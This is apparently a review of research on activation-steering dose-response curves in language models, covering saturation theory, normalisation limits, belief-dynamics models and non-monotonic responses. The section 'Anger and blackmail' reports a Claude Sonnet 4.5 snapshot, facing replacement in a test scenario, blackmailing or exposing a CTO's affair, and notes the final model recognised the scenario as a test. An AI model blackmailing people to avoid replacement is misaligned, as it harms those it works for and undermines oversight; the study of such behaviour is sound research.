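The size of the shift varied with the response level. In Llama, the agent setting needed 1.25 more units of steering to reach 10% of the full response but 0.78 more to reach 90%. The EC50 describes the shift only at the halfway level, but here the shift was in the same direction at every level Pinto checked.

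Evidence for a shift in the other direction is weaker, since only Llama showed a reliable increase. When Pinto left out the highest doses, where the steering vector no longer stood out from random ones, Llama's shift was +1.35, with an interval from −0.03 to +1.59 that just includes zero.

The cause of the shifts is also unclear. The chat prompts, unlike the agent prompts, included an instruction that encouraged the model to comply. This would make refusal harder to induce in chat, which could explain the lower agent midpoints in Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma but not the higher one in Llama. Activations were also 9% to 14% shorter in the agent setting in the five cases Pinto checked, so the same α was a larger relative dose there. This too should have lowered the agent midpoint in every model.

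Pinto tried to predict the shift in the midpoint from measurements taken before the model generated any text. The predictor had ranked the first four cases perfectly, and then all five when a fifth was added. But it predicted that the midpoint would rise for Gemma, and the midpoint fell. Until a predictor passes this kind of test, anyone who wants to steer an agent has to run a new sweep in the agent setting.

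### A midpoint created by collapse

The largest increase in fitted midpoint between chat and agent use in Pinto's data was an error. For inducing refusal in OLMo 2 7B, the midpoint rose by 20.4, from 16.7 in chat to 37.1 as an agent. But the agent's response had already reached 0.995 by a dose of 30, and it then fell to about zero at 43, where only 2 of 200 answers were still coherent.

Those two answers distorted the fit. Pinto's code discarded incoherent answers, which removed the dose of 43 from the chat curve, where no coherent answers remained, but not from the agent curve. With so few answers, the code could not estimate that point's uncertainty and substituted the smallest value it allowed, giving the least reliable point the greatest weight. The fitted curve fell from 0.73 to 0, with its midpoint between 30 and 43. That midpoint marked the dose at which the output collapsed, well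 above the dose at which refusal set in.

Pinto also calculated the shift from the doses at which the observed responses crossed the halfway level and got −3.6, in the opposite direction. Pinto rejected both figures and excluded the result. Plotting the fitted curve over the data would expose this kind of error, because a vector that induces refusal should not produce a falling curve.

Discarding failed answers can also bias a curve without reversing it. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) steered models towards longer or shorter reasoning and took the median length of the answers that did not fail. It warns that steering towards longer reasoning can cause more failures, and the failed answers can be disproportionately long. Suppose five answers would be 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 tokens long. Their median is 300, but if the two longest fail, the median of the rest is 200. Steering would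 then seem less effective than it was, and increasingly so at higher doses. Reporting the number of failures at each dose would reveal the problem.

### Uneven responses to adding and subtracting

A vector's effect can be monotonic and still be much larger in one direction. Sometimes the unsteered rate alone explains this. In the list-adding task, Claude cheated in 30% of unsteered runs, so steering could raise the rate by 70 percentage points but lower it by only 30. Separate slopes for positive and negative doses would show the difference.

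Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, found that steering text from calm to stormy was easy but the reverse was harder. They were making an art installation based on Joseph Conrad's novella about a ship in a storm. Cayley, a literary artist, rated all 529 paragraphs on the Beaufort wind scale, from 0 for calm to 12 for a hurricane. The team built a steering vector from the difference between the calmest and stormiest passages and tested it in Llama 3.2 3B at 28 layers and eight strengths. They steered five calm and five stormy passages in both directions, and used a linear probe fitted to the ratings to score how stormy each continuation was.

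This asymmetry may partly reflect how the team measured storminess. Coherence fell as steering became stronger, and Wei and colleagues note that the probe could rate garbled text as the height of a storm. If strong steering in either direction produced such text, the probe's scores would make storms look easier to start and harder to end. The team rated coherence and removed the least coherent settings before choosing which to use in the installation. With the remaining settings, steering followed the rise and fall of the storm in Conrad's story with a Spearman correlation of 0.80, so the asymmetry did not prevent a return to calm.

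The side effects can also depend on the sign of the steering. When Yu and colleagues steered the base version of Qwen2.5 7B at 0.4 of the residual norm, its MMLU score fell by 1.3 percentage points if they added the vector and by 5.2 if they subtracted it.

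## Why the response saturates

Steering curves level off for at least two reasons. First, a probability cannot exceed 1. Second, a transformer rescales its activations before using them, so making a very long steering vector even longer has little effect. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived both effects mathematically, the first in a simplified language model and the second for transformers in general.

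### The simplified model

The simplified model has no layers. It stores one vector h for each context (the text so far) and multiplies it by a matrix W to get the logits. Steering adds αv to h, where v is the difference of means between positive and negative contexts. The theory makes four assumptions:

1. Each concept is a set of tokens, and no token belongs to two concepts. In a small example, the three concepts are lower-case, capital and Greek letters.
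2. Each context contains tokens from only one concept.
3. Each token has only two possible probabilities, a higher one after contexts from its own concept and a lower one after all other contexts.
4. The model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly.

The first two are unrealistic, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge, because real texts mix concepts and abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed list of words. The fourth is close to true for the simplified model. When they trained such a model, its loss reached 1.3318, and the minimum possible was about 1.3317.

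The central result follows from the fourth assumption alone. Adding αv to h adds αWv to the logits, and Wv is the average logits after positive contexts minus the average logits after negative ones. In a perfectly trained model, each logit is the logarithm of the token's probability plus a constant shared by all tokens. Steering therefore raises the logit of token z by αM(z), apart from a shared constant that softmax ignores, where

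M(z) = average of log p(z) after positive contexts − average of log p(z) after negative contexts

Taimeskhanov and colleagues call M(z) the token's log-odds. If "joyful" has a probability of 0.008 after every positive context and 0.001 after every negative one, its M is log 8, or about 2.1. Softmax exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum, so the steered probability is

p_α(z) = p(z) exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) exp(αM(z′))

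Steering thus multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM(z)), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The starting probability p(z) depends on the prompt, but M(z) depends only on the texts used to build the vector.

Under the first three assumptions, M is positive for every token in the target concept and zero or negative for every other token. The choice of negative texts determines which tokens steering pushes down. If the negative texts all express one opposite concept, only that concept's tokens have a negative M, and unrelated tokens have an M of zero. If they cover all the other concepts evenly, every other token has a slightly negative M.

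### An example with three tokens

Suppose the prompt is "I feel" and only three tokens can follow: "ecstatic", "happy" and "tired". Their unsteered probabilities are 0.01, 0.20 and 0.79, and a joy vector gives them M values of 2, 1 and −1. At α = 1, the formula multiplies the probabilities by e², e and 1/e, which gives 0.074, 0.544 and 0.291. These add up to 0.908, and dividing by that sum gives the second row of the table:

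| α | "ecstatic" | "happy" | "tired" | Both joy words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.995 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.0004 | 0.9996 |

At first, "happy" gains probability from "tired". Once "tired" has almost none left, "ecstatic" takes probability from "happy" because it has a higher M. The combined probability of the two joy words keeps rising until it levels off near 1. An experimenter who measured only the probability of "happy" would wrongly conclude that strong steering makes the output less joyful.

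### Three theorems

The first theorem describes single tokens. As α increases, a token's probability changes at the rate

dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z) (M(z) − M̄(α))

Here M̄(α) is the average of M over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities at α. A token gains probability while its M is above this average and loses probability once the average passes its M. The average keeps rising because steering moves probability towards tokens with a high M. In the example, it starts at −0.57 and reaches 1 at α ≈ 1.69, where the probability of "happy" peaks at 0.71.

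Every token whose M lies between the lowest and highest values therefore has a probability with exactly one peak. As α increases, the probability keeps rising for tokens with the highest M and keeps falling for those with the lowest. Tokens outside the target concept peak at a lower α than tokens in it. Where each peak falls also depends on the prompt, so the best α for one prompt may be too high or too low for another.

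The second theorem concerns the whole concept. If P(α) is the combined probability of its tokens, then

log [P / (1 − P)] = r + ν(α)

The left side is the log-odds of the concept, and r is their unsteered value. The term ν(α) is the total contribution of steering. Its slope is the average M of the concept's tokens minus the average M of all other tokens, again weighted by current probabilities. This gap is always positive, so P always rises. The probability itself changes at the rate

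dP/dα = P(1 − P) × gap

The response saturates because the factor P(1 − P) shrinks as P approaches 1. It is 0.25 when P is 0.5, 0.0475 when P is 0.95, and about 0.005 when P is 0.995. In the three-token example, the probability of joy flattens even though successive units of α raise its log-odds by slightly more each time (2.1, 2.2, 2.4 and 2.6).

Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe the resulting curve as sigmoidal, or S-shaped. The theorem guarantees that the curve rises, but not that it is S-shaped. For example, suppose the concept has one token, with a probability of 0.3 and an M of 0.2, and two other tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 and M values of −5 and 0. The concept's probability rises from 0.30 at α = 0 to 0.64 at α = 1 and 0.69 at α = 2, then slowly reaches 0.92 at α = 10, so someone who stopped at α = 2 might mistake 0.69 for the ceiling.

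For other concepts, the result depends on their tokens. A concept whose tokens all have a lower M than the rest falls throughout. One that includes neither the highest nor the lowest M eventually falls to a probability of zero. (The paper's text describes the second case as a return to the unsteered value, but its formula and proof give zero.)

The third theorem describes the cost of steering. Cross-entropy loss is the average of −log p for the tokens that actually come next, so it rises when the model predicts text less accurately. For small α, steering raises it by approximately

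½ α² × (variance of M, averaged over contexts)

The increase in loss has no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum of its loss, where the slope is zero. In the three-token example, the loss rises by 0.004 at α = 0.1 and by 0.015 at α = 0.2, while the probability of joy rises by 3.6 and 7.6 percentage points. Doubling a small dose roughly doubles the gain in probability and quadruples the increase in loss, so weak steering adds relatively little loss for the probability it gains. Real models are not perfectly trained, so a small push in the right direction might slightly reduce their loss.

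*A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) had already used similar curves to describe experimental results. It modelled the change in a concept's probability with tanh(α), an S-curve, and the loss of fluency with a penalty that grows with α². The third theorem justifies the α² penalty only at small doses.

### How normalisation limits strong steering

In a transformer, unlike in the simplified model, the concept's log-odds usually cannot rise without limit, because each layer rescales, or normalises, the activation. A common form of normalisation, RMSNorm, divides the activation by its length and multiplies each entry by a fixed learned number, so only the activation's direction affects the result.

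After steering, the residual stream at the end of the model is

h + αv + R(α)

where R(α) is everything the later layers add. Those layers receive normalised inputs, so their outputs cannot grow without limit, however large α becomes. The term αv can, and eventually it outweighs the other two. The final normalisation then removes its length, and the logits approach those the model would compute from v alone. Neither the prompt nor α affects them any longer.

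The numerical example from the first section shows how quickly prompts become indistinguishable. The activations (2, 1) and (4, −2) point 53 degrees apart. Adding v = (3, 4) to both reduces the angle to 29 degrees, adding 10v reduces it to 4 degrees, and adding 100v to 0.4 degrees.

The proof assumes that the experimenter adds the vector at every token position. The next-token probabilities are then also the same after every word the model writes, which explains why very strong steering tends to produce repetitive text. The loss and the concept's probability both level off because the output stops changing as the dose increases. The concept's probability doesn't necessarily level off near 1. Its final value depends on which tokens the output matrix associates with v, and can be lower than at a moderate dose.

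Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, provide evidence that an activation's direction carries most of its information about a concept. They trained classifiers on activations from seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Classifiers given only the direction did almost as well as those given the whole activation, while those given only the length did little better than chance.

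If direction is what matters, each increase in dose achieves less than the one before. For an activation at right angles to v:

| Length of added vector ÷ length of activation | Angle turned | Projection onto v after rescaling to length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14° | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 27° | 0.45 |
| 1 | 45° | 0.71 |
| 2 | 63° | 0.89 |
| 4 | 76° | 0.97 |

The response is nearly proportional to dose up to about 0.5 and has almost levelled off by 4. If it levels off only because the concept's probability is close to 1, the log-odds will keep rising. If the log-odds flatten too, something else is limiting the effect, and normalisation is an obvious candidate.

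Length still matters for output quality. Aparin and Gaintseva turned activations to a fixed angle and varied only their length. At large angles, slightly longer activations reduced perplexity (a measure of how poorly the model predicts text) by a factor of up to 1.8, with little change in the concept. They suggest that a longer activation has more room for information other than the concept. The extra length may also help because the outputs of later layers turn a longer activation less.

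### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues looked for the predicted curves in eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen3 8B. They steered towards 12 concepts, including joy, evil, medicine and sycophancy, and typically built each vector from 500 positive and 500 negative texts.

Most of the eight tokens that were most probable at α = 200 rose and then fell in probability as α increased, and a few kept rising. Many of the eight were related to the concept, such as "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy. Fewer were related to it when early layers were steered.

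The peaks are only weak evidence for the simplified model. Probabilities add up to 1, so once a few tokens dominate, any other token that rose earlier has to fall. A stricter prediction is that the dominant tokens are those with the highest M. This was true for steering at the last layer but generally not at middle layers. That difference makes sense because the simplified model has nothing between the steered vector and the output.

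For whole concepts, they generated 32 answers to each of 12 prompts at every strength, and Gemma 3 12B judged whether each answer expressed the concept. Most of the curves they highlight were roughly S-shaped. Across the full set of models, layers and concepts, they describe the prediction as "more often true than false". The curves departed from it in several ways:

- Steering early layers gave erratic curves.
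- Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models.
- Harder concepts, such as lying, gave less regular curves than joy.
- At some strengths the most probable token was a hyphen or full stop, so the output contained less of the concept.

Another departure from the expected curve came from the judge. Steering Gemma 3 1B towards evil produced a curve that rose, dipped and rose again. The first rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil. Its instructions were to count any word linked to the concept, even if the text made no sense. Adding examples of related words that should not count removed most of the early rise.

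The correction is reasonable, but it was made after a curve didn't fit, and the paper shows its effect only for evil and joy in one model. A stricter judge might also change curves that already looked right. Because the instructions are lenient, a high plateau shows only that the answers contain concept-related words, and those answers could still be unreadable.

The predictions about loss were more accurate. On a million tokens of web text, the loss was lowest near α = 0, rose on both sides and levelled off under strong steering. The shape of the curve near zero matches the third theorem, and the plateau matches the normalisation limit.

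### Steering as a change in prior belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, derive an S-curve from different assumptions. They treat a language model as if it held a degree of belief in a concept, such as the idea that it should answer as a psychopath would. Bayes' rule then gives

log-odds of the concept = log prior odds + log-likelihood ratio of the prompt

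The prompt is the evidence, and the prior odds are those before the model reads it. The effect of steering follows in three steps:

1. An activation is a sum of concept directions, h = β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + …, all nearly at right angles to one another.
2. A linear classifier aligned with the concept's direction d₁ can read the belief from the activation, so the log-odds equal aβ₁ + b, where a and b are constants.
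3. Steering adds αd₁, which raises β₁ by α and leaves the other terms alone. The log-odds therefore rise by aα.

The increase is the same whatever the prompt, so Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change in the prior. Examples in the prompt, by contrast, count as evidence. If the prompt contains N questions with answers that fit the persona, the full model is

log-odds = aα + b + γN^(1−δ)

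The exponent makes each new example count for less than the one before. This discount is based on earlier observations of how models learn from examples. An ideal Bayesian reasoner, under the paper's other assumptions, would count every example equally.

Suppose a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and δ = 0.5. Without steering, the model needs 36 examples before the persona's answer has a 50% probability. At α = 1 it needs 16, and at α = 2 it needs 4. When the log-odds are near zero, a small change in either α or N can cause a large change in behaviour.

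Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with five sets of yes/no questions about psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. They varied the number of examples from 0 to 128 and used 29 steering strengths. For each set of questions, they fitted the equation's four constants to the results at most of the strengths and predicted the results at the rest. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities. The correlations were similar in Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B, but lower (0.87) for personas that Llama 3.1 8B already tended to adopt.

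These figures are impressive for an equation with four constants, but they are weaker evidence about steering than they appear. Many examples can push the probability close to 1 without any steering, so much of the variation that the equation predicts probably comes from changes in N. Of the 29 strengths, 21 lay between −1 and 1, where the response was nearly linear anyway. Most of the held-out strengths also lay between strengths used for fitting, so the test provides little evidence about strengths outside the fitted range.

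### Why balanced questions matter

In both theories, steering adds to log-odds, but the theories differ in what it acts on. In the reweighting formula, M(z) is fixed for each token, so a vector that raises the log-odds of "Yes" over "No" does so by the same amount on every question. In the belief-dynamics model, steering strengthens the concept, and the question determines which answer the concept makes more likely.

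The persona datasets can distinguish these possibilities because the persona's answer is "Yes" to half the statements and "No" to the other half. A vector that only favoured "Yes" would help on one half and hurt on the other, so it could not raise the average probability of the persona's answer close to 1. But moderate steering made the persona's answers much more likely overall, so the layers after the steered one must have combined the vector with the question. The simplified model cannot do this.

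At very high strengths, the average probability of the persona's answer moved towards 0.5, even with many examples in the prompt. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the model represents belief linearly only within part of its activation space. The normalisation limit offers a simpler explanation. If the output no longer depends on the prompt, the model might give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 on every question. The persona's answer would then have a probability of 0.9 on half the questions and 0.1 on the other half, which averages 0.5. Plotting the two halves separately would show whether the probability was near 0.5 in both or the model favoured the same answer throughout.

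*The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) warns of the same problem in experiments on games. A large dose can make the model produce one answer token regardless of which choice it stands for. Swapping the answer labels across trials then cancels the effect, so steering appears to do nothing. In one of its control experiments, the response had fully saturated by a strength of 0.5, so the study relied on smaller doses to test whether steering changed strategic choices.

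### Extending the straight line

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, modified the straight-line model to cover high doses. They measured the log-odds between matched positive and negative answers in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. As α moved away from zero, the log-odds typically changed in a straight line, then bent, then levelled off. To describe this, they multiply the linear part by a decay factor D:

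log-odds = (aα + β) D(α) + b

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)² / L)^(−p)

The constants α₀, L and p can differ between positive and negative doses. Xu and colleagues interpret D as a measure of how reliably the later layers can process the activation. In their view, this reliability falls as steering makes the activation less like those the model encountered in training. For steering vectors, the equation had an R² of 0.93 to 0.99. However, it has nine adjustable constants, so it could fit many smooth curves closely even if this interpretation were wrong.

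Normalisation alone can produce an equation of this form. Suppose the final RMSNorm were the only step between steering and the logits. Any logit difference would then be a linear function of α divided by the length of h + αv. That length is

‖h + αv‖ = √(A² + ‖v‖² (α − α₀)²)

where A is the length of the part of h at right angles to v. Dividing by it has the same effect as multiplying by D with p = ½ and L = A²/‖v‖², apart from a constant factor. With p = ½, the log-odds level off at a new value. With a larger p, they eventually return to b, which this simple form of normalisation could not explain unless the vector had no direct effect on the logit difference. The fitted values of p could therefore help show whether the later layers are failing in some further way.

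### What the theories leave out

The normalisation limit describes only extremely strong steering. Between small doses and the point where the prompt stops mattering, neither the simplified model nor the limit accounts for what a transformer's layers do to the vector. This middle range includes many of the doses that researchers use.

The belief-dynamics model assumes that concept directions are at right angles, so it leaves out effects on other concepts. In practice, the directions can overlap. *Stories in Space* (2026) found that steering towards sadness also changed a model's belief in anger, as measured by a linear probe. In the reweighting formula, one concept can affect another even without overlap, because the probabilities of all tokens must sum to one.

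Bigelow and colleagues also fitted their model to averages over 100 randomly chosen prompts for each number of examples. A good fit to these averages doesn't show that individual prompts respond equally, even though the theory predicts that they do. The theory also doesn't explain why steering typically worked at only one or a few layers, or why it had no clear effect in some models, including Phi-4-mini.

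Neither theory predicts a good steering strength in advance. The constants in the belief-dynamics model come from a sweep over doses. M(z) can be calculated without steering, but it reliably identified the dominant tokens only at the last layer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend a two-stage search. The experimenter first finds the strength at which the output clearly degenerates, for example because a few tokens take nearly all the probability. Among weaker doses, the experimenter then chooses the one that produces the most of the concept without raising the loss beyond a set limit.

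## When more steering produces less of the concept

Lambert's textbook states as a rule that a trait's expression rises monotonically with the size of the steering coefficient. With a vector for "evil", for example, the model's advice is slightly less ethical at α = 0.5, the model suggests manipulation and deception at 1.5, and it writes extreme content with apparent enthusiasm at 2.5. The book also cites a study by Feng and colleagues of ten vectors for the Big Five personality traits, in which a straight line fitted nine of the ten steering curves with an R² above 0.94. Lambert adds that researchers don't yet know how far the coefficient can go, and that some work suggests the effect eventually weakens.

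### Fifty behaviours in one model

The rule fails over a wide enough range of doses. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. They built each vector by difference of means and added it at layer 15 with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the behaviour, coherence and relevance to the question. The behaviour scores rose at small coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the largest coefficients. In their audit, Wu and colleagues found the same rise and fall in behaviour when they measured dose as a fraction of the residual norm. The textbook's examples stop at 2.5, so its rule may describe only the rising part of such a curve.

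The five kinds of behaviour responded differently:

| Kind of behaviour | Examples | Response to stronger steering |
|---|---|---|
| Style and format | Capital letters, double spacing | High peak; some kept improving |
| Persona archetypes | Pirate, vegan advocate | High peak at a modest coefficient |
| Personality traits | Extraversion, neuroticism | Lower peak, earlier decline |
| Misalignment | Deception, sycophancy | Lower peak, earlier decline |
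| Public figures | Marie Curie, Albert Einstein | Worst scores, early loss of quality |

The exceptions among the style behaviours make sense, because a judge can still recognise double spacing or capitals in incoherent text but is unlikely to find an incoherent answer conscientious.

The ranking of the other categories is less certain. When Bas and Novak compared steering with prompting, personality traits had the highest average score of the four categories they list (90.8), ahead of misalignment (71.3), persona archetypes (67.1) and public figures (51.4). This conflicts with the finding that archetypes peak higher than personality traits. Only the low score for public figures appears in both comparisons.

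For most behaviours, a straight line fitted to the scores sloped downwards. Suppose a behaviour scores 10 without steering, and 80, 60, 30 and 15 at coefficients of 2, 5, 10 and 20. All four steered scores are higher than 10, but a line fitted to them slopes downwards. Someone who saw only the slope would conclude that the vector suppresses the behaviour.

The position of the peak also depends on how many examples went into the vector. For a vegan persona, vectors built from few examples did best at low coefficients, while vectors built from many kept improving as the coefficient rose towards 10. Sampling noise could explain this. Suppose the true difference between the two groups of examples has a length of 3. With 10 examples, the estimate also contains random noise of length 4 at right angles to that difference. With 100 examples, the noise shrinks to about 1.3. At a coefficient of 5,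 both vectors push the activation 15 units in the true direction, but the 10-example vector also pushes it 20 units in a meaningless direction, compared with about 6 for the 100-example vector. The 100-example vector can therefore be used at a higher coefficient before it ruins the text. As this explanation predicts, Bas and Novak found that the measured difference between the groups shrank as they added examples.

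### Why a response can fall

More steering can produce less of the measured concept for at least three reasons. The output may become too incoherent to express anything clearly. The model may switch to a different but still fluent behaviour. Or the concept may still shape the output in a form that the measure doesn't count. Of these, only a switch in behaviour suggests that the direction represents something other than its label.

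Breakdown is easy to miss when a study combines the concept and text quality in one score. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered Qwen3.5 27B on 313 prompts and counted an answer only if it was both harmful and coherent. At α = 1, all 313 answers were coherent, but only one was harmful. Only 63 were coherent at α = 3 and four at α = 5, so the combined rate couldn't exceed 20% at α = 3 or 1.3% at α = 5, however harmful the text was. Coherence should be reported separately so that readers can tell whether a low score is due to weak steering, as at α = 1, or incoherent text, as at α = 5.

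A measure that covers too little of a concept can show a decline even when the text is fluent. Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed that the probability of one word can peak and fall while the probability of the whole concept keeps rising. The same can happen when the measure tracks actions instead of words.

### Anger and blackmail

Sofroniew and colleagues steered an earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario where it works as a company's email assistant. It learns from the emails that a new system will soon replace it, that the chief technology officer is in charge of the change, and that he is having an affair. The model can use the affair to blackmail him. The researchers didn't use the final version because it too often recognised the scenario as a test and never resorted to blackmail.

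The "desperate" and "calm" vectors had opposite effects at moderate doses, measured as fractions of the residual norm:

| Vector | −0.05 | 0 | +0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| Calm | 66% | 22% | 0% |

With the "angry" vector, the blackmail rate instead peaked near +0.025 and then declined. At +0.1, the model told the whole company about the affair, so it could no longer threaten the officer with exposure. Subtracting "calm" at −0.1 often had the same result.

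The drop in blackmail at higher doses is only weak evidence against the "angry" direction. If the direction represents anger, adding more of it should make the model angrier, and the messages at +0.1 were plainly furious. But blackmail also requires restraint, because the threat works only while the secret is kept. A little anger might make the model hostile enough to blackmail someone, while more might make it too angry to hold the secret back. In a separate test, adding "angry" made the model's replies to users harsher, as an anger direction should.

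Sofroniew and colleagues also ran six versions of the scenario 50 times each without steering, and found that blackmail was more common where "calm" readings were lower. In a few runs with negative "calm" readings, the model exposed the secret by emailing the whole company without contacting the officer, which didn't count as blackmail. Exposing the secret therefore isn't just a product of extreme steering.

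However, Sofroniew and colleagues arrived at this explanation by reading transcripts after they had seen the curve, and they say only that the decline "appears" to come from disrupted planning. A stronger test would count public disclosures at every dose and score the anger in the text separately. Suppose the model blackmailed the officer in 40% of runs and exposed him in 10% at one dose, then blackmailed him in 15% and exposed him in 70% at a higher dose. Blackmail would have fallen by more than half, but the share of runs in which the model used the affair against him would have risen from 50% to 85%. If the combined rate fell too, that would count against the explanation.

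The decline in blackmail under strong anger steering is evidence against the hypothesis that more anger always leads to more blackmail. Results for other emotions also suggest that blackmail is a poor measure of how strongly a vector expresses its concept. Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector reduced blackmail, and subtracting the "nervous" vector increased it, apparently because the model became confident and had fewer moral reservations. A safety tester who recorded only blackmail might wrongly conclude that strong anger makes the model behave better.

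### Telling a switch from a breakdown

Exposing the affair was a new behaviour, but it still expressed anger. In other cases, a fluent new behaviour no longer matches the direction's label. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, call this a mode switch and define it as a non-monotonic response in which the text stays coherent at the point where the curve turns. They sort steering curves into monotonic responses, mode switches and breakdowns. Before screening 50 features from a sparse autoencoder, they fixed three conditions that a mode switch must meet at some dose:

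1. The share of outputs containing words typical of the feature is at least 30 percentage points below its peak.
2. Fewer than 10% of outputs are degenerate, meaning that they have under 20 characters, repeat one word at least six times in a row or repeat one character at least 21 times in a row.
3. The unsteered model finds the outputs less than twice as surprising as its own, measured by cross-entropy loss.

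The conditions alone aren't enough, because a vector that suppresses its concept when subtracted could meet all three. The curve also has to reverse.

Three features in Qwen3 1.7B show the possible outcomes. The figures are the percentage of outputs with philosophical words for the first two features and with disclaimers such as "as an AI" for the third:

| Feature's label | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
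|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans creating art | 0 | 10 | 50 | 99 | 92 |
| Metaphysical questions | 3 | 18 | 49 | 51 | 1 |
| AI self-disclaimer | 3 | 73 | 88 | 34 | 0 |

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen class the art feature as essentially monotonic, with a small drop at the end as some outputs degenerate. The metaphysics feature is a case of breakdown, since 89% of its outputs at +1000 were word loops or meaningless strings.

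The disclaimer feature is harder to classify. At +500, the model stopped disclaiming feelings and began to describe itself as deep in contemplation. Introspective words rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100 words. The degeneration rules flagged none of the 96 outputs, but only 12 were fluent, with a varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word phrase, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. Most of the others repeated phrases about pondering and self-examination.

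Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen consider a feature in Gemma 2 2B, whose label also concerns disclaimers, their clean case. At −200, the share of outputs with disclaimers fell from 97% to 61%, and the share written as "we" rose from 6% to 100%. The vocabulary was as varied as in unsteered text, and 89% of outputs passed the stricter check for repetition.

But this change came from subtracting the feature, and subtracting a disclaimer feature should produce fewer disclaimers. The disclaimer rate never fell as the coefficient increased from −400 to +200. It did fall at +400, but no output there passed the repetition check. The Gemma result shows that subtraction can introduce a fluent behaviour missing from the label, but it doesn't show fluent text expressing less of a concept as the dose rises. The Qwen disclaimer feature is a better example of that, although most of its text was degraded.

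In the screen of 50 Qwen features, 38 were monotonic or flat, 11 broke down and one met the conditions for a mode switch. The rules misclassified that last feature. Its outputs were strings of words separated by commas, which no rule detected because the same word never appeared twice in a row.

The third condition, which limited surprise, passed the comma-separated strings and rejected the contemplative text. The strings were only 1.3 times as surprising as normal output, because repetitive text is easy to predict, while the contemplative text was 6.8 times as surprising. Any fluent change to an unexpected style will have high surprise under the unsteered model, so this condition tends to exclude the outputs the screen was meant to find.

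Comparing how varied the vocabulary was in steered and unsteered answers to the same prompts worked better, although Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen haven't checked their thresholds against human ratings. The screen is also weak evidence of how common mode switches are in general, because the text was usually already repetitive at the doses that changed Qwen's style. A feature in Llama 3.1 8B kept a normal variety of words even at the highest dose in its sweep, so a search there might find more mode switches.

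### Invented facts in summaries

Fluent text can also fail by being false. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered 13 models that were summarising chats, news articles and scientific papers. They used vectors for sentiment, topic, toxicity and readability, with coefficients from −5 to 5.

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, sentiment scores kept rising across the whole range of coefficients. Topic scores rose up to a coefficient of 2 but were lower at 5, where the text had degraded. The study tested no coefficients between 2 and 5, so the peak could lie anywhere in that gap. Toxicity barely changed below 2, probably because safety training had trained the model to avoid it.

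Braun and colleagues describe two stages of damage. First, the models invented facts that suited the steering, such as happy events that weren't in the source. At higher doses, they repeated words associated with the vector. The models invented facts more often when steered for sentiment than for readability, presumably because simplifying a sentence doesn't have to change the facts in it.

The first stage can make a sentiment curve look better. An invented happy event raises a summary's sentiment score but makes the summary less accurate. In the same Llama model, similarity to the reference summaries stayed stable only at steering strengths between about −1.5 and 1.5, though sentiment kept rising well beyond that range. A monotonic curve can therefore extend far into the range where the output is no longer a useful summary.

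Repetition can also raise or lower a score. A loop of toxic words counts as toxic, so the toxicity score may have risen because the text collapsed, whereas the topic score fell as the text degraded. Comparing two measures of the same property can reveal this effect. When Braun and colleagues combined steering with prompts in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, their two readability measures gave conflicting results for the text's complexity at coefficients above 2.

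Adding a prompt also reduced the dose needed. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, steering alone needed a coefficient of about 1.5 to shift sentiment by roughly 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. With a prompt that asked for the same sentiment, a coefficient of 0.5 was enough.

### Recovery from weak steering

The useful range also has a lower limit, because a model may resist weak steering. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered five models towards features unrelated to the question. In one example, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probabilities while steering it towards body positions. The model began by writing about standing, sitting and lying. Then, with the steering still on, it wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly relevant explanation.

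Llama 3.3 70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of steered responses and improved it in 3.8%. In the four smaller models, fewer than 1% of responses contained a successful restart. Without steering, the models did not restart in any of 7,892 trials.

Recovery seems to peak at an intermediate steering strength. When McKenzie and colleagues tried ten strengths, restarts were most common slightly below the strength at which first attempts averaged 30 out of 100. This is plausible, since very weak steering leaves the model nothing to correct, while very strong steering prevents a coherent correction. But the exact position of the peak is uncertain, because it was only 2.7% of about 226 responses, or roughly six restarts, of which about two improved the answer.

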